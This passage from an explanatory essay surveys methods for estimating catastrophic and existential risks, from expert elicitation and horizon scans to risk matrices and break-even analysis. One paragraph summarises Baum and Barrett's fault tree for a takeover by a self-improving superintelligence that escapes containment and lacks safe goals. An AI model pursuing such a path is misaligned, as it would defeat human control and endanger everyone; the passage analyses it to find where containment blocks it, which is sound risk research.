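The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates who had not taken part in the tournament. They gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction by 2100, close to the experts' 6%, and 2% to extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities written as odds, including one in two for a coin landing tails, one in 300,000 for dying by lightning, and one in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The institute then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to one in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to one in 30 million.

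Either format could have distorted the answers. Someone who has to give a percentage may think first of whole numbers, the smallest of which above zero is 1%. The examples in the follow-up may have pulled answers towards very long odds. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it isn't possible to tell from the results how much each mattered. One in 15 million seems too low in any case. On the estimates in the previous section, a star exploding or a gamma-ray burst occurring near the Earth before 2100 is more likely than that, although such an event might not kill everyone.

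Most respondents probably had no settled probability in mind and came up with one when asked, so it would be a mistake to take whichever of the two figures seems more sensible as the public's view.

It is less clear whether experts are equally suggestible. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% estimate for extinction caused by AI would become about one in 33,000. The background material for that question had also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, so the experts also had an obvious number to start from.

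One of the institute's next projects was to find better ways of eliciting small probabilities. A comment on that plan, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests testing how well each forecaster handles small probabilities and giving less weight to those who handle them badly. It also favours asking for comparisons, because someone with no sense of the difference between one in 1,000 and one in a million might still be able to say whether human extinction this century is more likely than their own death by lightning.

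## Qualitative assessment

Researchers can learn a good deal about a catastrophe without assigning it a probability. They can study how a hazard would cause damage, who could stop it and where the evidence is weak. Some of these findings are enough to act on. For example, an island that imports all its insulin through one port can arrange a second route without first estimating how often storms close the port.

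### Horizon scanning

A horizon scan looks for developments that few people have noticed but that may become important. The organisers recruit a panel with varied knowledge, and a typical scan then goes as follows:

1. Each panellist proposes a few issues and writes a short summary of each.
2. The organisers merge the duplicates and circulate the full list without names.
3. The panellists privately score every issue, for example from 1 to 100, on how new it is and how much it could matter.
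4. The organisers drop the issues with the lowest scores. Panellists look into the rest, including some outside their own field, and then argue about them as a group.
5. They score the remaining issues again in private, and the highest-scoring ones make up the published list.

*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) presents such a list. Beard and colleagues class the study as a qualitative use of the Delphi technique. Its 29 authors included plant scientists, existential risk researchers and people from private firms, one of which was Gryphon Scientific, which assessed the American research on altered viruses.

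Averaging the scores can place one risk above another that most panellists think matters more. Suppose three panellists give a cheap DNA printer 90, 40 and 30, and give a new crop virus 50, 45 and 35. The printer has the higher average, 53 against 43, although two of the three panellists scored the virus higher. The organisers can avoid this by turning each panellist's scores into a ranking before combining them.

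A place on the list means that the panel thought an issue deserved more attention, not that it is likely to cause a catastrophe. A familiar danger such as nuclear war would score badly for novelty. The choice of panel also matters. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) returned to the same field three years later, and 18 of its 36 authors had also worked on the first scan. Any agreement between the two lists is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate panels would be.

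### Scenarios

In scenario work, participants describe one path to a catastrophe in detail. They can start from a hazard and ask what it would lead to, or start from the outcome and ask what must have come before. For example, a group might start with a famine that has killed half of humanity and work backward. Just before the famine, food stores ran out and countries stopped exporting grain. Before that, harvests failed for several years because an enormous volcanic eruption had sent sunlight-blocking particles into the upper atmosphere.

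The group then asks what could have broken each link. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) identifies no credible way to prevent the first, the eruption itself. Proposals for dealing with the particles, such as containing them with tents in the stratosphere, are untested. The later links look more promising, because people could store more food, learn to produce food without sunlight, or agree in advance to keep trading. The group can reach this conclusion without knowing how often volcanoes erupt.

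The usual danger is that a good story seems more probable than it is. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely, since an eruption followed by an export ban can't be more probable than an eruption alone. Psychologists call thinking otherwise the conjunction fallacy, and Beard and colleagues list it among the biases that affect judgements of catastrophic risk. A group that studies only one story may also prepare for that story and miss others. It can reduce this danger by tracing several paths to the same outcome and looking for links they share.

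### Critical systems, spread and failed prevention

Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, turned the search for shared links into a general scheme, which they published in *Futures* in 2018. They describe each scenario by three components:

- The critical systems that the threat disrupts. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples range from the human body to the climate, food supply and electricity.
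- The mechanism that spreads the harm around the world. It may be natural, such as wind or ocean currents, or a human network, such as air travel or the internet. Some threats, such as viruses and computer worms, also copy themselves.
- The failures to prevent or limit the harm, by individuals, by institutions and at the international level.

An asteroid causes a global catastrophe if people fail to deflect it, dust from the impact spreads through the air, and the loss of sunlight ruins the food supply. A volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war could damage the food supply in much the same way. Avin and colleagues conclude that food production that can withstand several dark years may deserve more attention than people who study each hazard separately would give it.

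The scheme can be applied to a single hazard, such as the accidental release of a virus from a laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby disagreed with Fouchier about the probability of such a release.

| Component | Accidental release of a virus |
|---|---|
| Critical systems | Human bodies first, then health care, food and power if too many workers fall ill |
| Spread | The virus copies itself and travels with people, and perhaps through air or water |
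| Individual failures | Lack of skill, or a poor sense of the danger |
| Institutional failures | Bad incentives, or too few staff and resources |
| International failures | Too little monitoring and enforcement |

The failures come from Avin and colleagues, and the effects on food and power extend their example. The table shows that Fouchier's safety measures, such as cabinets, vaccines and quarantine, all depended on his own laboratory and its workers. Lipsitch and Inglesby's complaint that laboratories fail to report accidents suggests a need for outside monitoring. The table does not settle which estimate is better, but monitoring would be worth improving whichever side was right about the probability.

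The third component, the failures, is the hardest to use. A pandemic that begins because a country failed to monitor animal diseases can affect the same systems and spread in the same way as one from a laboratory, but it needs a different policy. Avin and colleagues made a table of the systems and spread mechanisms for eight scenarios, but found it difficult to add the failures because they split each scenario into many smaller ones. They hope that unexplored combinations of systems and spread mechanisms will lead researchers to dangers nobody has considered, though they accept that even a complete search would not guarantee this.

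### Vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, think the field pays too much attention to spectacular hazards. They borrow a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

Existential risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

Vulnerability is a weakness in human society that makes people more likely to succumb to a hazard, and exposure is the way the hazard and the vulnerability come into contact. An earthquake is a hazard, but it threatens a town only if the town's buildings would collapse and it is in an earthquake zone.

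Liu and colleagues do not put numbers into the formula. Its main use is to show that someone can reduce a risk by working on any of the three factors. They divide vulnerabilities by how they arise:

- Some come with being human, such as the need for regular food, water and air.
- Passive vulnerabilities come from a failure to act. The world has no warning system for supervolcanoes, for example.
- Active vulnerabilities come from things people have done carelessly. Farmers around the world have come to rely on a few staple crops, which a single disease could destroy.
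- Intended vulnerabilities are ones people keep on purpose. A country that is ready to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack accepts a greater chance of accidental war because it wants to deter its enemies.

Exposure can be divided in a similar way. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans, although the city remained unsafe even with better defences. People may have good reasons to stay in such a place, including its history and culture, since safety is seldom the only thing they want.

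Liu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a minor shock could end in an existential catastrophe if society were fragile enough. They rely on accounts of past civilisations that fell suddenly after small disturbances. But those collapses were local and humanity survived them all, so although they suggest how a global collapse might begin, they are weak evidence that it would be permanent.

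The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Liu and colleagues list misaligned artificial intelligence, meaning AI with aims that conflict with ours, as an intended vulnerability, although hardly anyone would create it on purpose. They also list AI as an indirect form of exposure. Two researchers could easily put the same problem in different categories, so we cannot conclude much from how many problems each category contains.

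### Likelihood and confidence

Qualitative language can also accompany a probability. The IPCC, the international climate panel, uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how well supported the finding is. Its main likelihood terms have fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means no more than 33%, "very unlikely" no more than 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1%. For anything between 33% and 66%, the panel writes "about as likely as not".

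Confidence levels range from very low to very high. The scientists who write a chapter choose a level by judging the quality and consistency of the evidence. They don't express confidence as a percentage, because it describes the support for a finding rather than the chance of an event.

Suppose a doctor says that two treatments each have a 50% chance of working. Her first estimate is based on the records of 10,000 patients, and her second is a guess. A patient choosing today might not care about the difference, but a hospital deciding which treatment to study should, because new evidence will hardly change the first estimate and could change the second completely.

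Beard and colleagues commend the IPCC's approach because it can reflect a field's particular weaknesses, such as scarce evidence, unreliable models or disagreement among experts. They think existential risk researchers often hide such weaknesses to protect their reputations. Researchers who admit uncertainty may seem less credible, and those who explain their reasoning make their mistakes easier to find. Separate terms for confidence would at least make it routine to admit uncertainty.

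However, researchers would have to change the likelihood scale before using it for extinction. A 0.9% chance this century and a one in 120,000 chance are both "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is about 1,000 times greater. The climate panel seldom needs to distinguish between such small probabilities, but researchers who study extinction often do.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

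The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks. They asked a research centre run by RAND to do the work. The resulting report, by Willis and colleagues, gives estimates "where feasible" and otherwise describes what determines the risk. Its chapter on method includes a section called "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities".

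For each of six hazards, their summary describes the worst consequences, the likelihood and the quality of the evidence. The last two are shortened here.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid about 3 km across | Once every 10 million years or so | Geological record and observations of space |
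| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming of over 4°C | Good on temperature in the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Pandemic | No figure; human behaviour makes one more likely | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, weak on accidents and engineered pathogens |
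| Supervolcano | Once every 15,000 years or so | Clear that super-eruptions happen, limited on their global effects |

The evidence column helps prevent some misreadings of the likelihood column. The asteroid figure is for an impact that would cause global devastation, while the volcano figure is only for an eruption, whose global effects nobody understands well (P1 without P2, in Baum's terms). A reader who looked only at the likelihood column might wrongly conclude that supervolcanoes are more than 600 times as dangerous as large asteroids.

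Willis and colleagues also reach conclusions about trends without estimating the level of risk. They expect the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall over the next decade, and the danger from the other four to rise, although they are unsure how much the risk from AI will change. They conclude that global catastrophic risk overall will probably increase. This seems reasonable, but it depends on a quantitative judgement, made without figures, that any fall in the two natural risks would be smaller than the rise in the others.

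Their advice also depends on the evidence. They recommend that governments plan for a hazard when adequate evidence supports the assessment, and fund research to reduce the uncertainty about other hazards. Where research cannot remove the uncertainty, they want planners to allow for it.

### Vague words and coarse grids

The main objection to qualitative assessment is that people can agree on a word and mean different things by it. Suppose an adviser tells two ministers that a deadly pandemic is "unlikely" in the next ten years. One takes this to mean a 20% chance and wants to stockpile vaccines, while the other takes it to mean one in 1,000 and would rather spend the money elsewhere. They may argue about the cost of vaccines without realising that they disagree about the risk. Fixed definitions help only if readers remember them. On the IPCC's scale, for example, "unlikely" includes a one-in-six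 chance, the risk of dying in Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, and a reader who forgets this may assume a much smaller risk.

Many organisations try to make such words more systematic with a risk matrix. This is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and each square has a score or a colour. Suppose a government uses these bands for the coming century:

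| Score | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Fewer than 1 million |
| 2 | 1–10% | 1 million to 100 million |
| 3 | Over 10% | More than 100 million |

The risk matrix ranks hazards by multiplying their scores for probability and number of deaths. The first hazard has a 9% chance of killing 90 million people, so it gets 2 × 2 = 4. The second has an 11% chance of killing 1.1 million, so it gets 3 × 2 = 6. The second therefore ranks higher, although its expected loss is 121,000 lives and the first's is 8.1 million, about 67 times as many.

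The top band causes a further problem for existential risk because it treats a disaster that kills 150 million people in the same way as human extinction. More bands would make such errors smaller, but the scores would still be a rough substitute for multiplying probability by severity. If the government has estimates good enough to place each hazard in the right band, it could usually learn more from the estimates themselves, and without them the scores are only guesses that look systematic. A matrix is safer for recording why people are worried about each hazard than for ranking the hazards.

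### Whether priorities need numbers

Some futurists respond to uncertainty by describing many possible futures and the decisions that might lead to each. Beard and colleagues think this is not enough, because people who want to reduce existential risk must decide what to work on first and sometimes accept more of one risk to reduce another. They argue that both tasks require quantifying the risks, although Baum doubts that every decision needs a number.

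AI surveillance, an example that Liu and colleagues discuss, shows why. It might help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian regime find and crush its opponents. A qualitative study can identify both effects and suggest safeguards, but if the safeguards are imperfect, somebody must judge which effect is larger. Suppose that surveillance lowers the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from 1% to 0.5%. It may be worth having if it adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny, but it almost certainly isn't if it adds 2, even though the same verbal description fits both cases.

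Avin and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own scheme. A policy that helps against several hazards does not automatically deserve priority, because its cost and effectiveness and the probability of each hazard also matter. Resilient food supplies might help after an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, but they might still be a poor use of money if they would probably fail in all three cases.

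The reply is that false precision misleads people too. Liu and colleagues count overconfidence in our ability to foresee risks as a vulnerability, along with probabilistic methods that underestimate extreme events. A government that trusts a low estimate may stop preparing. Beard and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that an inaccurate or insufficiently detailed model can give decision-makers false confidence.

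A precise ranking of risks may mean little when the estimates are very uncertain. Suppose a foundation has estimates of 0.3% for one risk and 0.2% for another, and each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, there is only about a 58% chance that the first risk is larger. The foundation would do better to work on whichever risk it could reduce more cheaply.

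But it needed the numbers and their margins of error to discover this. If its advisers had called both risks "low", it could not have told whether they were nearly equal or 100 times apart. The danger of false precision is therefore a better reason to publish the uncertainty with the estimate than to withhold the estimate. Beard and colleagues accept that simpler statements to the public may be justified, but they want other researchers to get a clear account of the method and its uncertainty.

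## Choosing a method: quality, effort and whether a number is needed

A foundation that wants an estimate and its margin of error must first choose a method, and some methods take far more work than others. Beard and colleagues rated ten of them on a four-point scale from Very Low to High, using four criteria:

- Rigour: how well the method draws on information from many fields, turns it into a judgement and takes in new evidence.
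- Uncertainty: whether analysts can say how confident they are, avoid ignoring or exaggerating sources of doubt, and correct for their own biases.
- Accessibility: how little time and expertise the method needs, and how few other obstacles a small research group would face.
- Utility: whether scientists and other people find the results credible, and whether the results help anyone to manage the risk.

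The table lists the methods from easiest to hardest. An asterisk marks a rating that Beard and colleagues were less confident about. "Structured elicitation" covers expert training, the Delphi technique and similar procedures. The last column, which is not part of the survey, is the sum of the scores for rigour, uncertainty and utility. Very Low counts as 0, Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, and split ratings count as their midpoint.

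| Method | Accessibility | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility | Quality total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments | High | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | 0 |
| Individual judgement | High | Low/Medium | Very Low | Low | 2.5 |
| Extrapolation and simple models | High | Low | Low | Low | 3 |
| Surveys of experts | Medium* | Medium | Low | Low | 4 |
| Prediction markets | Medium* | Medium | Low | Low | 4 |
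| Fault trees | Medium* | Medium | Low | Medium* | 5 |
| Weighted expert judgement | Low | Low/Medium | Low | Low | 3.5 |
| Structured elicitation | Low | High/Medium | Medium* | Medium* | 6.5 |
| Bayesian networks | Low | High/Medium | High | Medium* | 7.5 |
| Adapted large models | Very Low | High | High | High | 9 |

In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum notes that methods that rate well for rigour, uncertainty and utility tend to rate poorly for accessibility. The totals for those three criteria show this pattern. Methods with High accessibility average 1.8 out of 9, those with Medium average 4.3, those with Low average 5.8, and the only method with Very Low accessibility scores 9.

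These totals only illustrate the pattern. The ratings are informal and ordinal. They rank the methods without measuring the distance between them, so the step from Very Low to Low might be much bigger than the step from Medium to High. Adding the scores also gives the three criteria equal weight, whereas Beard and colleagues say that each criterion's importance depends on what the estimate is for.

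Fault trees match expert surveys on rigour, uncertainty and accessibility and score higher on utility, so they come out ahead whatever weights one uses. Yet Beard and colleagues name surveys, along with simple models, as the best of the more accessible methods, which contradicts the ratings in their own table. Bayesian networks also match or beat structured elicitation on every criterion, but Beard and colleagues single out structured elicitation for wider use. They value it for bringing together people from different disciplines, an advantage the ratings may not fully capture.

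### What the extra work buys

Weighted expert judgement is the clearest exception to Baum's trend, with a total of 3.5 and Low accessibility. Nobody has a record of predicting extinction, so testing experts adds work but does little to improve the estimate. Extra effort seems to help only when there is more evidence or expertise to draw on.

The institute's research on nuclear war shows what makes this kind of analysis time-consuming. In *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2019) describes 60 historical incidents that his group compiled, from a 1946 crisis over Iranian Azerbaijan to the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. The group then had to judge how close each one came to war. The Hawaii alert is fairly easy to judge, because someone with the authority to launch nuclear weapons would have had to receive it and act on it in the 38 minutes before it was corrected,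 and nothing suggests that this nearly happened. Other incidents are harder because the historical record is ambiguous and scholars disagree about it.

That was only for the probability of war. According to GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, the group's study of the consequences drew on physics, civil engineering, toxicology, economics, sociology and meteorology, among other subjects, and still covered only a small part of the topic.

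The trade-off may also arise partly from which methods people discuss. Researchers would abandon a difficult method that gave poor results, and an easy method that gave excellent results would soon have replaced the others. The remaining methods would show a trade-off even if effort and quality were unrelated among all conceivable methods. This makes little difference to a research group that has to choose from the ten methods in the table.

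### Improvements that cost little

Beard and colleagues accept Baum's trade-off in their rejoinder, but hold that the field "could easily improve" in both rigour and accessibility. Their survey gives a good idea of how:

- Researchers could state their reasoning, for instance by giving a separate figure for each hazard. Beard and colleagues think this might even make it easier to reach a judgement, in which case accessibility would improve along with rigour.
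- They could report their uncertainty. An analyst who extrapolates from past events can usually calculate a range with simple statistics, and a person who gives an opinion can give a range too.
- They could drop discredited estimates. It takes no effort to stop citing a figure from a working paper that nobody can find.

Beard and colleagues also think researchers could choose their methods better. At present the choice seems to depend mainly on the hazard, so people who study artificial intelligence run surveys and people who study volcanoes count eruptions. Beard and colleagues would prefer the choice to depend on a team's resources and on how people will use the findings. Pamlin and Armstrong did not make clear how they arrived at the probabilities in their report on twelve global risks, and Beard and colleagues suggest using the Delphi technique or the IDEA protocol for any update. That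 is good advice, but it isn't easy to follow, because they themselves rate the accessibility of such methods as Low.

Baum and the survey can both be right if most researchers use their methods less well than they could. Suppose that a carefully reasoned opinion takes one day and deserves 4 out of 10 for quality, while a well-run expert panel takes six months and deserves 8. In practice, many opinions come without reasons or a range and deserve 2, and many panels are careless and deserve 5. Taking more care would add very little work and raise the scores to 4 and 8. The trade-off between quality and effort would remain, because nobody could reach 8 in a day.

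The ratings reflect both what a method allows and how people use it. Beard and colleagues rate simple models Low for uncertainty, but note that analysts often neglect the statistics that would let them do better. If the most careless analysts tend to choose easy methods, better practice would remove part of the trade-off in the table, though probably not all of it. Someone who puts an honest range around a guess may find that it runs from 0.01% to 10%, which reflects their uncertainty better than a single figure but isn't much more useful for making a decision.

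### Decisions that need no number

Baum also questions whether researchers always need to estimate the probability. If an action would reduce a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million. Baum gives the example of turning off the light when leaving a room, which reduces the risk from global warming very slightly, saves money, and takes only the effort of flipping a switch.

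The saving on electricity makes even that effort worthwhile. The same reasoning covers some larger decisions. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, discuss "co-benefits", which are benefits unrelated to catastrophic risk. People who walk to work instead of driving get healthier and spend less on fuel. If those benefits alone make walking worthwhile, the decision doesn't depend on how much it reduces climate risk.

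A number is also unnecessary when one option is better in every respect that matters. Nuclear power stations reduce greenhouse gas emissions, but they may help more countries acquire nuclear weapons. GCRI points out that energy conservation and renewable energy also reduce emissions without adding to the risk of nuclear war. If those alternatives are clearly preferable, nobody needs to work out whether nuclear power does more good than harm.

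Baum adds that decision-makers often care less about the final number than about the analysis behind it. Baum and Barrett describe a fault tree for a catastrophic takeover by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than humans. The main path requires that such a system is physically possible, that people build an AI that starts to improve itself, and that they neither contain it nor give it safe goals. It also requires that the AI does not adopt safe goals on its own and that nothing deters it. Even without knowing any of the probabilities, a developer can see from the tree where containment or safer goals would block this path.

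Their historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who said that research on nuclear winter influenced him to act against the danger of nuclear weapons. That research described what a nuclear war would do to the climate, not how likely a war was.

Some decision-makers will not use any analysis. They may have to act too quickly, or work for an agency that is supposed to deal with local and likely problems. GCRI concludes that people who care about catastrophic risk often spend too much time on analysis and too little talking to decision-makers. Baum admits he has done this himself.

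### When a number decides

Few actions have no downside at all, because money spent on one thing is not available for another. Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on a reserve of food or on ordinary health programmes, which would save one life for every $5,000, or 2 million lives in total. The reserve would last 20 years. It would save 400 million people if a catastrophe blocked out the sun in that time, and nobody otherwise. If the probability of such a catastrophe is p, the reserve saves more lives on average when

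p × 400 million > 2 million

The two options are equal when p is 0.5%, the break-even probability. Two advisers who disagree only about p can therefore reach different decisions. One who puts p at 0.1% expects the reserve to save 400,000 lives and should prefer the health programmes, while one who puts it at 2% expects the reserve to save 8 million and should prefer the reserve.

If their estimates were 1% and 5%, however, both would choose the reserve, so the government would gain nothing by settling their disagreement about the risk before making this decision.

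More generally, a measure that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L breaks even at a probability of

p = C / (r × L)

The result depends as much on how the loss is valued as on the cost. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, found published values for preventing a global catastrophe that ranged from $10 billion to infinity. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and halves the probability of a catastrophe. It breaks even at an initial probability of 20% if the loss is valued at $10 billion, and at 0.002% if the loss is valued at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. If the loss is valued as infinite, the measure is worth buying at any probability above zero.

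Someone who believes the loss would be infinite needs no estimate to approve a measure that might reduce the risk. But the same reasoning would justify every other such measure, so it can't help anyone choose between them. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) instead tries to put a monetary value on reducing these risks. It suggests that societies may invest so little in reducing them because people can't compare the benefits with those of other spending.

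### Choosing among many actions

Baum and Barrett's integrated assessment would put all the major risks, and the actions that could reduce them, into a single study. It asks what the risks are, how big they are, what could reduce them and by how much. They adapt a formula from Barrett for the expected cost-effectiveness of an action a:

cost-effectiveness = X × [P(no action) − P(a)] / C(a)

P(no action) is the probability of global catastrophe if nobody takes the action, P(a) is the probability if somebody does, C(a) is the cost of the action, and X is the severity of a global catastrophe. If X is the same for every action, it cancels out when an analyst compares two actions, so the analyst doesn't have to assign a value to civilisation. Baum and Barrett acknowledge that this assumption ignores differences in severity between catastrophes, and that an infinite X may not simply cancel out.

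The formula uses the change in probability, not the probability itself. Suppose one hazard has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and another a 0.1% chance. A grant could reduce the larger risk by one part in 200, or 0.025 percentage points, or it could halve the smaller one, a reduction of 0.05 points. The grant would do twice as much good spent on the smaller risk. Beard and colleagues are right that people need numbers to set priorities, but this funder would choose the wrong hazard by relying on a list of each hazard's probability.

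A limited budget makes the choice harder. Baum and Barrett compare it to the knapsack problem in mathematics, in which someone has to choose the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. Suppose a funder has $10 million and three options, each of which it must fund in full or not at all:

| Action | Cost | Reduction in risk (percentage points) | Reduction per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
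| Early-warning system | $6 million | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| Grain store | $5 million | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| Virus monitoring | $5 million | 0.06 | 0.012 |

The warning system is the most cost-effective, but it leaves too little money for either of the other projects, so the total reduction is 0.09 points. The grain store and the monitoring together use the whole budget and reduce the risk by 0.13 points. The funder could not have found this out from a verbal description of the three projects.

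Some actions protect against several risks at once, so deciding on them requires less precise knowledge of each risk. To decide whether to build a food reserve, a government needs to know the chance that something will block out the sun, but not how that chance divides among wars, asteroids and volcanoes. Baum and Barrett say that such overlaps somewhat reduce the need for quantification, although the size of the risks still matters when comparing the reserve with other options.

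### Trading one risk against another

Baum and Barrett agree with the survey that people need numbers when an action reduces one risk but increases another. They describe such decisions as "highly sensitive to risk quantification". One of Baum's examples is nuclear disarmament, which could make a major war less severe but more likely.

An analyst may need to know only the ratio between two risks. Suppose a planned set of nuclear power stations, which renewable energy can't replace, would cut the risk of a climate catastrophe by 1% of its present level and raise the risk of a catastrophic nuclear war by 0.5% of its present level. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the stations reduce the total danger as long as the climate risk is more than half the war risk. An analyst who is sure that the climate risk is at least as large as the war risk can recommend the stations without knowing whether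 either risk is 0.1% or 10%. An analyst who thinks the climate risk could be anywhere from a tenth of the war risk to twice as large has to find out more.

Baum therefore agrees with the survey more than his doubts about quantification might suggest. He says that trade-offs of this kind are common and that decisions about scarce money and attention also need numbers. In his newsletter about the exchange, he wrote that many decisions could depend on how people quantify these risks.

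### How much analysis to pay for

The break-even probability can also guide the choice of method. Suppose someone makes a quick estimate for the food reserve that could be ten times too high or too low. If the estimate is 0.01%, the true figure should be no more than 0.1%, well below the break-even point of 0.5%, and the government can reject the reserve without further study. If the estimate is 1%, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, so a slower, more rigorous method might change the decision. GCRI similarly recommends working in stages, because a small initial study can show whether a larger one would be worth the time.

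Barrett applies a formal version of this idea, the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better a decision-maker could expect to do if research removed all the uncertainty before the decision. Barrett calculates it from cost-effectiveness to avoid putting a price on lives, but a simpler calculation shows how it works.

Suppose the government thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The average is 1.05%, so without research it would build the reserve and expect to save 4.2 million lives, 2.2 million more than the health programmes would. If it knew the right figure, it would build the reserve at 2%, saving 6 million more lives than the health programmes would, and choose the health programmes at 0.1%. On average, it would then save 3 million more lives than if it always chose the health programmes. Knowing the right figure would therefore save an extra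 800,000 lives on average, and saving that many through the health programmes would cost $4 billion.

No real study would remove all the uncertainty, so $4 billion is an upper limit on what the government should pay for one. If the two possible figures were 1% and 5%, perfect information would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government would build the reserve either way. GCRI warns that calculations like these add work, and says researchers must ultimately use their judgement about which analyses to pursue.

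Cases are hardest when the plausible range includes the break-even point and no available method would narrow that range. GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis* says the institute will quantify a risk only when there is "a sufficiently rigorous basis for doing so". This policy avoids misleading figures, but the government must still accept or reject the reserve. If it accepts the other figures in the example and rejects the reserve because the catastrophe seems too unlikely, it is implicitly assuming a probability below 0.5%.

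## How context changes what a probability claim means

The 0.5% break-even point for the food reserve applied to 20 years. Suppose an adviser tells the government there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that blocks out the sun. If she means within 20 years, the government should build the reserve. If she means within a century, the chance over 20 years is about 0.2%, and the health programmes would save more lives.

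In their rejoinder to Baum, Beard and colleagues argue that the context in which someone quantifies a hazard affects which kinds of claim are appropriate. Rowe and Beard had discussed the idea two years earlier in a working paper. They say people use a probability "in context" when it helps them decide how to spend money on reducing a risk, and "out of context" when they want, for example, to justify more research or draw attention to a problem. Problems arise when people take a figure produced for one use and apply it to another.

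### The period a figure covers

If a yearly risk r stays the same, the risk over N years is

1 − (1 − r)^N

At a risk of 0.2% a year, the chance of getting through one year is 99.8%, and the chance of getting through a hundred is 0.998^100, or 81.9%. The risk over a century is therefore 18.1%. Multiplying 0.2% by 100 gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it includes the risk in years after the catastrophe has happened. The error grows as the annual risk rises. At 2% a year, multiplying by 100 gives 200%, but the correct figure is 87%.

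Probability estimates for different periods often appear side by side. Rowe and Beard's catalogue includes two 5% estimates from Pamlin and Armstrong's report on twelve global risks, one for nuclear war over 100 years and one for extreme climate change over 200 years. Each is for a case severe enough to set off a chain of events that could end in the collapse of civilisation. At a constant rate, 5% over 200 years is about 2.5% over 100, so the estimated nuclear risk per century is about twice as high.

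A single probability for a century also doesn't show when the risk occurs. A risk of 0.2% a year for a hundred years comes to about 18%, and so does a risk of 2% a year for ten years and none afterwards. Shelters that take 20 years to build would help only in the first case.

Some estimates are about the past. Carl Lundgren calculated in 2013 that the first 66 years of the nuclear age had carried a 61% chance of nuclear war, an average of about 1.4% a year. Anyone who applies his figure to the next 66 years assumes those years will be as dangerous as a period that included most of the Cold War.

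### Warnings that change the risk

A warning can lower the risk it describes by prompting people to act. The survey's "business as usual" assumption, that efforts against a risk stay the same, is partly a way to deal with this.

Suppose a researcher estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 0.2% a year under business as usual, or 18.1% over a century. Ten years later, governments act on her warning and cut the risk to 0.05% a year. The chance of a catastrophe over the whole century is then 6.3%. If the century passes safely, somebody will probably say that she exaggerated, even though her estimate was correct for the policy she assumed.

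Predicting how governments will respond does not always avoid this. Suppose they will act only if she publishes a figure of 10% or more. If she publishes 18.1%, they act and the true figure is 6.3%. If she publishes 6.3%, they do nothing and the true figure is 18.1%. No single figure would be right, but she can publish both and say which policy each one assumes. This is also more useful to the governments, because the difference between the two figures is how much acting would reduce the risk.

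### One century or all of them

Time periods matter even more in arguments about the whole future. Bostrom estimated 10 million billion future lives and concluded that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad accepts the multiplication but thinks the result is misleading.

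Thorstad, then a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, distinguishes the risk in one period, such as a century, from the cumulative risk over many periods. Bostrom's 10 million billion people can all live only if humanity lasts for a billion years, so the reduction in risk must apply to the chance of a catastrophe at any time in those ten million centuries. But people alive today can mostly affect only the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few.

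If the risk is constant, it must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Thorstad notes that many advocates of reducing existential risk put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. A reduction that sounds tiny could therefore require an enormous improvement in safety, sustained for longer than complex animals have existed.

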